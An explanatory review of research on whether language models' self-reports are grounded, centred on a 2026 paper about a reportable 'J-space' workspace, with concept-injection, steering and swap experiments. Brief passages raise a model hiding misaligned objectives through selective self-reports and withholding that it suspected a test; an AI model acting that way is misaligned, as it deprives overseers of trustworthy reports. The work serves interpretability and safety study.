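# Does an internal workspace of reportable concepts make language models' self-reports more trustworthy?

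## What it would take to trust a model's report about itself

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Chat assistants built on these models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, readily answer questions about themselves, including how sure they are, why they recommended a drug or whether they suspect that someone is testing them. A self-report is a model's statement about its own internal states, reasoning, dispositions or experience. Trustworthy self-reports would be a safety tool that anyone who can type could use. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, offered a new reason to take self-reports seriously. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) argues that language models keep a small set of internal representations that they can put into words and also use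 for silent reasoning. The paper likens this set to the "global workspace" of neuroscience, a shared channel that, on one theory, makes a piece of information available to the whole brain at once.

A simple sum shows why self-reports need such support. Anthropic researchers asked an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1, and add the tens. But the researchers had also traced the computation inside the network, and Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a different method. The model estimated the rough size of the total on one path, worked out the last digit on another in parallel, and combined the two. The tracing method captures only a fraction of what a model computes, even on short prompts,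 but the paths it found here do lead to 95. Anthropic's tentative explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such hints.

The school-method answer looks like a confabulation, a plausible self-report that does not derive from the state it claims to describe. The wording alone can't show this, because a model that did carry the 1 would produce the same sentence. So would a model that used no information about its internal states, because its training text is full of people explaining sums. Occasionally a detail is clearly false. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini for a short poem about elephants and an account of its creative process. The last of the account's six steps included reading the poem aloud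 several times, which Gemini had no means of doing. Omitting that detail would have made the account more believable without connecting the other five steps any better to what the network did.

### Four questions to put to a self-report

"Can we trust it?" runs together four properties that can come apart.

- A report is *grounded* if the state it describes causes it, so that changing the state changes the report. A model whose stated confidence rises and falls with its internal confidence, but always comes out twenty points too high, gives grounded reports that are not accurate.
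- A report is *accurate* if its content matches the state. A model that ranks job applicants and cites their experience, which did count, is accurate as far as it goes, but its report is incomplete if the order of the list counted too.
- A report is *complete* if it leaves out nothing that mattered to the behaviour in question. A model could name everything that shaped a piece of code and still keep back, when someone asks what else it noticed, that it took the exercise for a test. That is complete about the code and not candid.
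- A report is *candid* if it states what the model has access to, without withholding or distorting it. Claude's account of its sum may well be candid, since nothing suggests that the model had access to the two parallel paths and hid them. It is still not grounded.

A self-report can also be accurate without being grounded in what it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but the model may give it only because its developers trained it to, without examining its own architecture.

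The sections below treat the four separately, partly because two of the failures look identical from outside. Incomplete and uncandid reports both leave something out, but a model giving an uncandid report has access to what it omits. Incomplete reports therefore call for better access, while uncandid ones call for a more honest model.

### What there is to look at inside

Whether a report is grounded depends on what caused it, so testing it properly requires intervening on the network's internal activity. Only a few terms are needed to describe how this is done.

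A model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, called the *residual stream*. This vector serves as shared memory for the network's successive stages, or *layers*, each of which reads from it and adds to it. Gurnee and colleagues explain that at the first layer the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. By the last layer, the model can read its prediction of the next token from the vector. The vector's value at one layer and one position is an *activation*.

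Many concepts correspond to *directions* in the space of a model's activations. To find a direction for "all caps", Lindsey recorded a model's activations on a prompt in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. The difference is a vector that roughly represents the concept, though it may also carry other meanings for the model.

*Steering* adds a concept to an activation *h* by replacing it with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, and *α* sets the strength. The model's text then drifts towards that concept. *Ablation* removes the concept by replacing *h* with *h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*, and whatever stops working depended on the concept. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers fit to labelled examples. It scores an activation by a weighted sum of its numbers, without changing the activation. A successful probe shows that the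 activations contain some information, but the model may never use it. If steering or ablation changes a report in the expected way, the report depends on what the experimenter changed. Concept injection, in which researchers steer a model with a known concept and then ask it what it notices, relies on this reasoning.

Both stages of a language model's training can lead to self-reports that aren't grounded in what happens inside the model. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which includes many human descriptions of thinking, doubting and deciding. From these it can learn to sound introspective. *Post-training* then turns the model into an assistant with a name and a consistent manner, and can teach it to describe itself in a set way regardless of its internal processes.

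### Rival definitions of introspection

The usual name for a self-report that comes from the right place is introspection, and researchers disagree about how much the word should demand.

Comșa and Shanahan propose a "lightweight" definition under which a report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the state to the report. The elephant poem doesn't meet this definition, but their second example does. It concerns *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Gemini has no direct access to that setting, but when run at a low temperature, it looked back over its own sober replies and correctly guessed that the temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the setting influenced the text, which in turn informed the report.

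Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think a causal link between a state and a report of it is not enough for introspection. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever helped cause him to say so, yet nobody would call this introspection. He lacks *privileged access*, which means knowing something about yourself that an outside observer with the same evidence could not infer. Song and colleagues count a process as introspection if it yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

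They also reran the temperature case on four newer models, two from OpenAI and two from Google. They asked for a factual, plain or crazy sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. Whatever the true setting, the models nearly always called their temperature high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one. In a second test, the models were no more accurate than chance, and a model judged its own temperature no better than other models did. This result favours the stricter definition, and it also means that the temperature case fails the lightweight definition for these four models, because reports at chance level are not accurate.

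Other studies sometimes find privileged access. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour on hypothetical prompts. Llama 3 70B predicted itself with a 17% accuracy advantage over GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o had been trained on records of Llama's behaviour. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no such advantage when they compared models' judgements about grammar with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. Lindsey recounts their argument that a model predicts any similar model well, and is most similar to itself. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still calls the evidence mixed.

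Lindsey defines introspective awareness by four criteria. The first two are accuracy and grounding, in the senses given above. The third, *internality*, requires the causal path to run inside the network and not through text the model has already written, which rules out the temperature case. The fourth, *metacognitive representation*, requires the model to register a fact about its own state ("there is a thought about love here") before or while it reports it, rather than just translate the state into words. Lindsey concedes that the paper's experiments give only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion.

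Li (2026), from MIT, makes a fourth proposal in *Introspective Interpretability*, calling a model introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency". Self-consistency means that the model's description of itself matches its behaviour or its mechanisms. Privileged means that the model describes itself better than a second model could, given the same resources and the same inputs and outputs. Unusually, Li wants causation to run both ways between the description and what it describes. For example, if developers train a medical model to stop changing its diagnoses to fit users' suggestions, its description of itself should change. If they instead train it only to say that it ignores users' suggestions, its diagnoses should change. Li grants that it may be impossible to enforce this for every kind of intervention.

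The definitions disagree about a thought experiment of Lindsey's. An experimenter asks a model what it is thinking about and, at the same moment, stimulates neurons that push it towards the word "love". The model begins "I am thinking about", as the question invites, and the stimulation leads it to finish with "love". The report is accurate, and the state caused it through a process inside the network. But it fails Lindsey's fourth criterion, because the model did not recognise its own state before it said the word. It seems to meet Li's definition, because the description fits the state and changes with it, and a second model reading the same conversation could not have guessed the word. Li deliberately leaves metacognition out of the definition, seeing no obvious practical benefit in it for interpretability.

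In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set an even stricter standard. They agree that introspection requires privileged access but deny that privileged access is enough. Everything a model does is a computation over its hidden states, including labelling a film review as positive, and no one calls that introspection. The paper reserves the word, in its strong sense, for a second-order process, which takes as input a representation of another computation in the same system. They argue that behaviour alone cannot establish that such a process exists.

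The "love" report seems good enough to trust, even without metacognition. It correctly named the active concept, and it did so because that concept was active. The lack of metacognition would matter if the same model were asked whether it notices anything unexpected in its thoughts, because a tendency to say "love" would not answer that question. Metacognition therefore affects how many kinds of questions a model can answer about itself more than whether a given answer can be trusted.

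None of these definitions requires candour or completeness, though Li's medical example comes close to requiring completeness. A model could meet the strictest definition while naming one real cause of its answer and omitting three others. Lindsey raises the worse possibility that a model with real introspective access might learn to hide misaligned objectives by reporting its states selectively.

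### The human precedent

People confabulate too. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, described in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants saw pairs of faces, picked the more attractive one and then explained their choice. On some trials the experimenter had secretly swapped the photographs. Participants reported the swap on only 13% of those trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, and on most of the rest they gave reasons for preferring the face they had rejected. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* groups this "choice blindness" with Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 paper on people's mistaken explanations of their own behaviour and with research on split-brain patients. Lindsey found something similar in Claude Opus 4.1. The model disowned a word that the experimenter had inserted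 into its response, but when the experimenter also injected the matching concept into its earlier activations, it accepted the word and invented a reason for it. However, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in their part of *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite the psychologists Ericsson and Simon for the view that people do have genuine introspection, but largely of slow, serial thought rather than automatic processing. They suspect the same division in Claude and offer the sum of 36 and 59 as a sign of it, while granting that the evidence is still thin. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also reports measurements of pupils and behaviour that point to covert detection of the swaps. Some participants who said nothing may have registered the swap, so failing to report something does not prove a lack of access to it.

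Gurnee and colleagues describe a division of this sort in language models, between a small store of contents that a model can both report and reason with and a much larger volume of automatic processing. If that is right, then of the four questions, the store seems most likely to help with grounding. When a report and a piece of reasoning draw on the same contents, editing those contents should change both, and the report is then not a separately learned story like the carried 1. The report could still be inaccurate, since a model can put the wrong words to a real state. Completeness looks harder, because processing outside the store may shape an answer without ever appearing in the report. Access to the contents doesn't guarantee candour, which also depends on what the model does with them.

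## How the reportable workspace was found and tested

Gurnee and colleagues searched for this store using one of its supposed properties, that a model can put the store's contents into words. They built a tool that picks out such contents, then tested whether the model also reasons with them. They ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5.

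### The Jacobian lens

The tool is the *Jacobian lens*, or *J-lens*. A small change to a model's activation at a middle layer passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector, which determines the next-token prediction. It also shifts the final-layer vectors at later positions, because the model's computation at those positions uses earlier activations. If the change is small enough, the shift is proportional to it. The *Jacobian* is the matrix of these proportions, and each entry gives how much one number in the final-layer vector changes per unit change in one number in the activation.

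On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes up what a model could say with what it is about to say. In a prompt that asks for a capital city, a nudge towards "France" makes "Paris" more likely. In a prompt about money, the same nudge makes "euro" more likely. Over many prompts these effects differ and largely wash out, while the tendency to mention France itself remains. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian. Let *h*(*t*) be the activation at position *t* in the chosen layer, and *f*(*t*′) the final-layer vector at the same position or a later one. Then

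*J* = E[ ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*) ],  with *t*′ ≥ *t*

E averages over all starting positions, all positions from each one onward, and a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. Each layer has its own matrix *J*.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, wrote a public review of the work at Anthropic's request. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) gives an example of why the later positions matter. In "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model looks up "basketball" while still processing "Jordan". The word is unlikely to come next but may well come soon, so a method that considered only the next token could miss it.

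To read an activation, the researchers replace all the remaining layers with *J*:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*))

Here *W* is the model's *unembedding matrix*, which turns a final-layer vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Sorting the probabilities gives a short list of words that the activation inclines the model to say, on average across contexts. Each token also has its own direction at each layer, called its *J-lens vector*, which is the matching row of *WJ*.

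Older lenses also produce word lists. The *logit lens* applies *W* directly to a middle-layer activation, as if the later layers changed nothing, and it becomes unreliable in earlier layers. The *tuned lens* uses a linear map trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the final answer and miss the intermediate steps.

Later work helps explain what the averaging keeps. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) studied Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model. The average Jacobian loses almost everything over a gap of 39 layers, and its top token matches the model's output only 2% of the time. Yet the same matrix still carries "Italy" across the gap on the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Wang and Reid conclude that a few directions survive because their effects agree from prompt to prompt.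 *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives a similar preference for effects that stay steady along the text and across contexts, and confirms it on open models. However, *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) shows that the average weighs positions unequally, with the Jacobian's strength concentrated on outputs close to the starting point and on a few specific positions. What the model could say and what it is about to say therefore differ only in degree under the lens.

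### What counts as J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that equal a sum of at most *k* J-lens vectors, each with a weight of zero or more, and they usually set *k* no higher than 25. Without these limits, the J-space would be the whole residual stream rather than a small privileged part of it, because a vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has numbers, so J-lens vectors can in general be combined to reproduce any activation. For a given activation, an algorithm called gradient pursuit searches for the closest sum that meets the limits. That sum is the activation's J-space component, and the rest is its non-J-space remainder.

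The J-space is a union of cones, though it is often mistakenly called a linear subspace. Each cone contains the sums that one choice of *k* J-lens vectors can produce without negative amounts. A linear subspace would also contain the sum of any two members and the negative of any member. But two activations that each use 25 different J-lens vectors may need 50 when added together, and the J-space's definition does not allow a negative amount of "Soccer". *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) therefore avoids the word "subspace". Because no single projection can delete the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues have to suppress it by finding which directions are active at each position and removing those.

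The J-space behaves like a workspace only in the middle of the network. In Sonnet 4.5, lens readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Coherent content appears about 38% of the way through and lasts until about 92%, after which the readings just give the next token. Within that band, a typical activation has about 25 active J-lens directions, which together make up less than 10% of it, measured by variance.

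Twenty-five directions represent fewer than twenty-five separate ideas, though, because related words appear together. After Sonnet 4.5 reads "shark", for example, its J-space also contains "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When the researchers gave it lists of unrelated words, its J-space held only about six of the words read so far at any point, counting every layer in the band, and only one or two at any single layer.

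### Swapping Soccer for Rugby

To test whether reports come from the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the lens reading, and the model answered "Soccer". This correlation does not show that the J-space caused the answer. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, says the J-space could be like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

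So the researchers edited the supposed scoreboard by measuring how much of the Soccer and Rugby vectors the activation *h* contained and swapping the two amounts at every token position. Let *V* be the matrix whose columns are those vectors. The amounts are *c* = *V*⁺*h*, where *V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *V*, and the edited activation is *h* + *V*(σ(*c*) − *c*), where σ swaps the two entries of *c*. An activation with 5 units of Soccer and 0.2 of Rugby would end up with 0.2 of Soccer and 5 of Rugby, and everything outside those two directions would stay the same. After this swap, the model answered "Rugby".

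The researchers repeated the swap across fourteen categories, including countries, languages and animals, choosing replacements that were not among the model's ten most likely answers. After the swap, the replacement was among the top five in 88% of trials. This is a looser standard than the model saying the word, but the edit usually moved an unlikely answer close to the top.

The researchers also tested whether the swap depends on the J-space or would work with any direction that encodes rugby. They made concept vectors without the lens by recording the model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about" some concept, then subtracting the average for a hundred other concepts. They split each vector into its J-space component, which held a median of only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They then repeated the swap with each part, scaled to the same size. The replacement reached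 the top five in 59% of trials with the J-space component, but in only 5% with the remainder.

A component with 6.5% of a vector's variance has about a quarter of the vector's length, so scaling it to match the remainder enlarges it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The comparison therefore shows that J-space directions influence a report much more than the remainder does at equal size, but not that they outweigh it at the sizes that occur naturally.

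The remainder's 5% might have reached the report without going through the J-space, or later layers might have used the remainder to rebuild the concept inside the J-space. To tell which, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the remainder swap while *clamping* the relevant J-lens amounts, which means holding them at their values from an undisturbed run at every position and layer. The effect fell to zero, so the 5% had depended on the J-space too. They found a similar pattern when they split concept vectors the same way in tests where they injected a thought for the model to detect.

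### Does the lens only find what it was built to find?

The obvious objection is that the test is circular, because the lens selects directions by their average effect on a model's output, so editing them should change that output. Gurnee and colleagues accept that some link between lens readings and reports holds by construction.

The objection also weakens the evidence from splitting concept vectors into two components. Removing the J-space component takes out the directions that most promote the relevant words, so the remainder was always likely to be bad at producing them. Clamping has a similar problem because, in the last layers, a word's J-lens vector is close to the direction that makes the model output that word. A clamp that reaches those layers could block the word regardless of how the model computed it.

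Unspoken reasoning is a better test, because the definition of the lens doesn't predict it. In one prompt, the model completes a sentence about how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. Before it can say "8", the model must work out that the animal is a spider, a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. "Spider" appears in the lens reading at middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped the spider vector for the ant vector, the model's top answer changed from "8" to "6". The formula picks out the ant vector because it makes the model more likely to say "ant", and doesn't involve legs or the number six.

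The same test covered 50 prompts that each required one unspoken step. After the swap, the answer that fit the new concept ranked first in 70% of trials on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Swapping the spider and ant vectors took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network (the median) than swapping the numbers directly, which suggests that the model uses the animal before it has worked out the number. If the animal swap worked because the spider vector happens to contain some "8" and the ant vector some "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

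Another check also identified concepts without using the lens. For each unspoken concept, the researchers built a probe by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept in different ways and asked different things about it. They then split the probe into a J-space component and a remainder. The table compares the results of this experiment, which used 90 prompts, with those for reports.

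| What the researchers swapped | Reports: replacement reaches top five | Two-step questions: matching answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The remainder had a larger effect by itself on the two-step questions, but most of that effect also disappeared under clamping. This clamp is more convincing than the one for reports because it held the unspoken concept fixed, not the answer. The model could still answer "6", but it rarely did unless the animal in the J-space was changed.

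The model can also use the same directions to answer several kinds of question. Gurnee and colleagues swapped France for China in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, and each answer changed to the one for China. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the answer matching the swapped-in concept ranked first in 76. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly present in the J-space. Swaps worked least often for number words, perhaps because the model handles small numbers elsewhere, or because the vectors for number tokens poorly match how it represents numbers internally.

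In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) raise a subtler worry, that an ordinary swap can miss how one part of a network uses a message from another. The receiving part may combine the message with other information it has, or it may pass on an answer that the message already contains. In their test, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. They replace the message about who has the ball with one from a different story, in which Bill has it and is in the kitchen. When asked where the football is, a network that combines information answers "hospital", and one that passes on a ready-made answer answers "kitchen". Two of their small models had the same results on accuracy, ablation and an ordinary swap, even though one combined information and the other passed on a ready-made answer.

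The spider swap is an ordinary swap in this sense. But the ant vector is averaged over general text, not taken from a run in which the model had just worked out how many legs an ant has, so it is less likely to already contain the answer "6". For relay to explain the China results, the China vector would have to carry "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" at once, and the model would have to select the right one for each prompt. Relay therefore seems unlikely, though He and Wu's test would be a good one to run on the J-space itself, as their own experiments mostly use small networks built for the purpose.

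### Repeating the tests on other models

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over only 25 prompts. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on reports, and tests with several languages worked. Tests of arithmetic and planned rhymes failed, which Nanda thinks may have been due to experimenter error or a less capable model. The two-step questions seemed to work at first, but swapping the final answer directly always worked better than swapping the unspoken step.

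That last result matters for the circularity objection because Nanda has another explanation for such cases. A model might represent Paris as a general "Frenchness" plus "is a capital city", and France as the same Frenchness plus "is a country". Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, it could find Frenchness and "capital city" at the same time and add them, without first identifying the country. Swapping France would then change the answer because France and Paris share Frenchness. Nanda suspects this explains the Qwen result, since many of the facts Qwen could handle were pairs of that kind. Nanda rejects this explanation for Claude because, in the relevant layers, swapping the intermediate step worked better than swapping the answer.

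Nanda still finds the main claim convincing, and interprets the J-space as approximating a "working memory" in which a model stores intermediate results that many circuits can use. The lens will miss some contents and show others that aren't there, so Nanda expects it to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses in safety audits than for confirming them.

Wang and Reid repeated a larger set of experiments in September 2026, on the same Qwen model and on two *looped* models, which run the same layers several times. Ouro-2.6B runs all its 48 layers four times. Huginn-0125 ran a core of four layers sixteen times in these tests.

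| Test | Claude | Qwen3.6-27B | Ouro-2.6B | Huginn-0125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap changes a report (top five) | 59–88% | 69% | 80% | 98% |
| Swap changes a two-step answer | 54–70% | 52% | 29% | 6% |
| One swap serves different questions | 40% | 42% | 38% | 13% |

Qwen's results are close to Claude's, so the weaker effects in Nanda's replication seem more likely to come from its method or prompts than from a difference between the models. The results don't settle the Frenchness question, because a successful swap fits both explanations. Wang and Reid also removed the direction for the concept a question was about. Qwen kept 72% of its correct answers, while removing an unrelated word's direction changed none of them. But Qwen did not report injected concepts.

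Results from Huginn show that swaps can control a model's reports without reliably controlling its reasoning. Swaps redirected Huginn's reports almost every time but hardly ever redirected its two-step answers, partly because it often gets such questions wrong anyway. For example, when asked for the pre-2002 currency of the boot-shaped country, the model answered "the Euro", and "Italy" barely registered in its J-space.

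Other work extends the findings to different kinds of model. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. It showed them pictures of national flags and asked questions about the country's capital, so the model had to identify the country and then its capital. Changing only the model's representation of the unspoken country could redirect the final answer, and changing the capital as well did so more often. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) found J-space representations in Mamba models, which carry information forward in a memory called a recurrent state. On every model, reading the recurrent state together with the residual stream worked better than reading the residual stream alone in at least five of six groups of tests. A lens on the residual stream alone would therefore miss part of the contents in such models.

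The J-lens does badly on GPT-2, a much older model. In the two smallest versions, with 124 million and 355 million parameters, the simpler logit lens recovers the next token better at 33 of 34 layers, and it also predicts the next few tokens better. The J-lens in that comparison was fitted on just 30 text sequences, but refitting it on 150 made little difference, and on larger models ten prompts work almost as well as a thousand. GPT-2's small size is therefore a more likely cause than the shortage of text. The comparison measured how well each lens predicts output and involved no swaps, so it provides little evidence about whether GPT-2's reports depend on particular directions. On open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, most of the main findings hold, most clearly in the largest.

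### Is it a global workspace?

A set of reportable representations is not yet a global workspace. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, writing for Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, separate three claims of increasing strength:

- *Privileged set:* some representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use.
- *Privileged stream:* those representations also hang together, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
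- *Global workspace:* the stream also has the structure that the neuroscientific theory describes. Specialised modules work in parallel, compete for limited space in the stream, and all receive whatever gets in.

They find strong evidence for a privileged set and some signs of a stream, but they aren't fully convinced that a stream exists.

Much of the disagreement concerns broadcast. Gurnee and colleagues found that, in the middle layers, the network's processing blocks amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. They also identified a small group of *attention heads*, the components that move information between token positions, that copy J-space contents especially faithfully. Switching off those heads pushed a third of the top 25 lens words out of the top 25 in the worst-affected layers, compared with 14% for random heads. Butlin and colleagues reply that the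 lens selects vectors for their effects on output, so their wide influence is unsurprising. The vectors could all be influential for different reasons, and the attention heads might carry only fragments of the J-space. The circularity objection is stronger here than it is against the spider swap.

Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory, are more enthusiastic. They call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research and regard the J-space as an analogue of the human workspace. But they also list differences. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back and forth between regions, while a standard language model passes information through its layers once for each token. Twenty-five active concepts would be many more than the three or four items usually attributed to human working memory, although they accept that many of the 25 are facets of one idea.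 They also wanted to see *ignition*, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of content into the workspace.

Gurnee and colleagues later tested for ignition by blending two country names into one ambiguous input, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". The activation followed the proportions of the blend in early layers, then switched sharply from one country to the other from about the start of the workspace band. Wang and Reid saw a sharp switch in Qwen too, but a much more gradual one in Ouro and none in the readable part of Huginn. Ouro and Huginn are looped models, which are closer to the brain in that they reuse the same circuits, so if anything one would expect ignition to be clearer in them. Wang and Reid still conclude that both have a workspace.

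Nanda takes no strong view on the comparison with neuroscience and considers it the least interesting of the paper's claims. A privileged set is enough to show that self-reports are grounded, because a report can depend on the state it describes whether or not that state belongs to a unified stream. A unified stream would matter if a model's accessible contents sat in several separate stores. The model might then report truthfully from one store while reasoning with another. The spider swaps and the probe experiment are evidence against such a separation in Claude for simple facts, because the same kind of direction controls both the report and the reasoning.

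### What reports the evidence covers

The lens can test only reports whose contents match single tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) explains that a token's rank in the lens depends on how well the activation lines up with that token's own direction. A concept that takes several tokens has no direction of its own. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a model's true workspace might include separate representations for a sheepdog, or for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on. They call this hypothetical space the W-space and expect the J-space to match it only in part.

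*A Bag of Concepts?* (November 2026) points to the same gap. It used probes to find out where three open models represent who did what to whom. The probes identified the roles with about 98% accuracy from the full residual stream, but with only 57–59% accuracy from the J-space, where guessing would give 50%. This was no better than their accuracy from a random set of directions of the same size. For a sentence like "the dog bit the man", the J-space as the lens measures it might contain "dog", "man" and "bit" without showing which of them did the biting. Language models can still answer that question, so either their reports draw on something outside the workspace, or the workspace contains representations that the lens can't pick out. Until someone finds out which, the swaps give no reason to think that a model's report of *how* it connected two ideas is grounded.

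The evidence is much better for simple contents. When Claude names the sport it has chosen or the language of a passage, its answer depends on what is in the J-space, and changing that content usually changes the answer.

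## Concept-injection experiments

Sonnet 4.5 can answer "Rugby" after a swap without noticing the interference. Concept injection tests whether the model can notice it, by asking whether it detects a concept unrelated to the conversation. As in the "love" example, a tendency to say the word doesn't determine whether the right answer is yes or no.

### Lindsey's protocol

Lindsey ran the test on nine Claude models, the newest being Opus 4.1. The concept vectors came from "Tell me about" prompts, which Gurnee and colleagues later borrowed. The vector for "bread", for example, is the activation just before the model replies to "Tell me about bread", minus the average activation for other words.

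The researcher first tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. The model replies "Ok." The researcher then announces Trial 1 and asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. On injection trials, Lindsey adds the concept vector to the residual stream at one layer, from just before the words "Trial 1" to the end of the model's reply.

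A reply counts as a success if it makes sense, reports detecting an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and names the concept correctly. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. The order requirement excludes replies in which the model could have inferred the concept from what it had already written. In one such reply, the model denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then said it had found a thought about amphitheaters.

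Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect a thought. Most failures were denials, some of them odd. After an "ocean" injection, a model said it detected nothing and that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Under very strong injections, the model talked about the concept as if it were in the room, or produced garbled text.

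Lindsey tested two simpler explanations for the reported detections. An injection might push the model towards "yes" whatever the question, but the same vectors did not make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer is no. Or the model might claim a detection because that is the easiest way to start talking about the injected concept, such as bread. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to let the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials.

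The explanation at the start of the prompt matters, though. When Lindsey left it out and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 replies hinted at the right concept. In ordinary use, nobody tells a model that its thoughts may come from an outside source, so the 2-in-50 result is probably the better guide to what it would report unprompted.

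### Thoughts, text and intentions

The "bread" vector comes from activations that the model produced while reading the word "bread", so the model might process an injection as if it were text. To test this, Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence, then asked the model either to name the word that came to mind or to repeat the sentence. The grader matched the word to a list of ten, so chance was 10%, and the repeated sentence had to be exact. Every model did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. Lindsey does not find this very surprising, since some attention heads could retrieve the text and others the more abstract contents. The result is also fragile, because the Opus models did much worse without the words "Answer immediately" in the prompt.

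In Lindsey's test of intentions, Opus 4.1 tended to disown a word that the experimenter had inserted into its response. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, it did so less often if the experimenter had also injected the matching concept before the word. Lindsey compared this effect with that of injecting a random other concept. Injecting the matching concept after the word had no similar effect, so Opus 4.1 seems to judge whether it meant a word partly by checking what was active before the word appeared. Injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network and was ineffective at the two-thirds layer that had worked best in the test of injected thoughts. Lindsey takes this as a sign of several separate mechanisms. If so, a model that reports one kind of state well may be bad at reporting another.

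Lindsey also tested whether models can control what they represent by telling them to copy out a sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. All the models represented the concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, but most represented it above the baseline even when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as the direct instruction. In Opus 4.1 the concept faded to baseline by the final layer, so it had no effect on the copied text.

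Gurnee and colleagues observed the same ability with the J-lens. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven", neither of which appeared in the copied text. This shows that a model can load chosen content into its workspace without saying it, though controlling a thought isn't the same as reporting it.

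### Noticing something without knowing what

To succeed in Lindsey's test, a model must both detect an injection and name the injected concept, and the two responses may have different causes. Naming is easier, because adding a "bread" vector makes a model more likely to say "bread" about almost anything. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, describe a general version of this worry, which Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett call *causal bypassing*. An intervention may produce an accurate report by a route that skips the state the report is about. Morris and Plunkett regard the detection half of the test as the best existing safeguard against this, since a vector for bread has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection.

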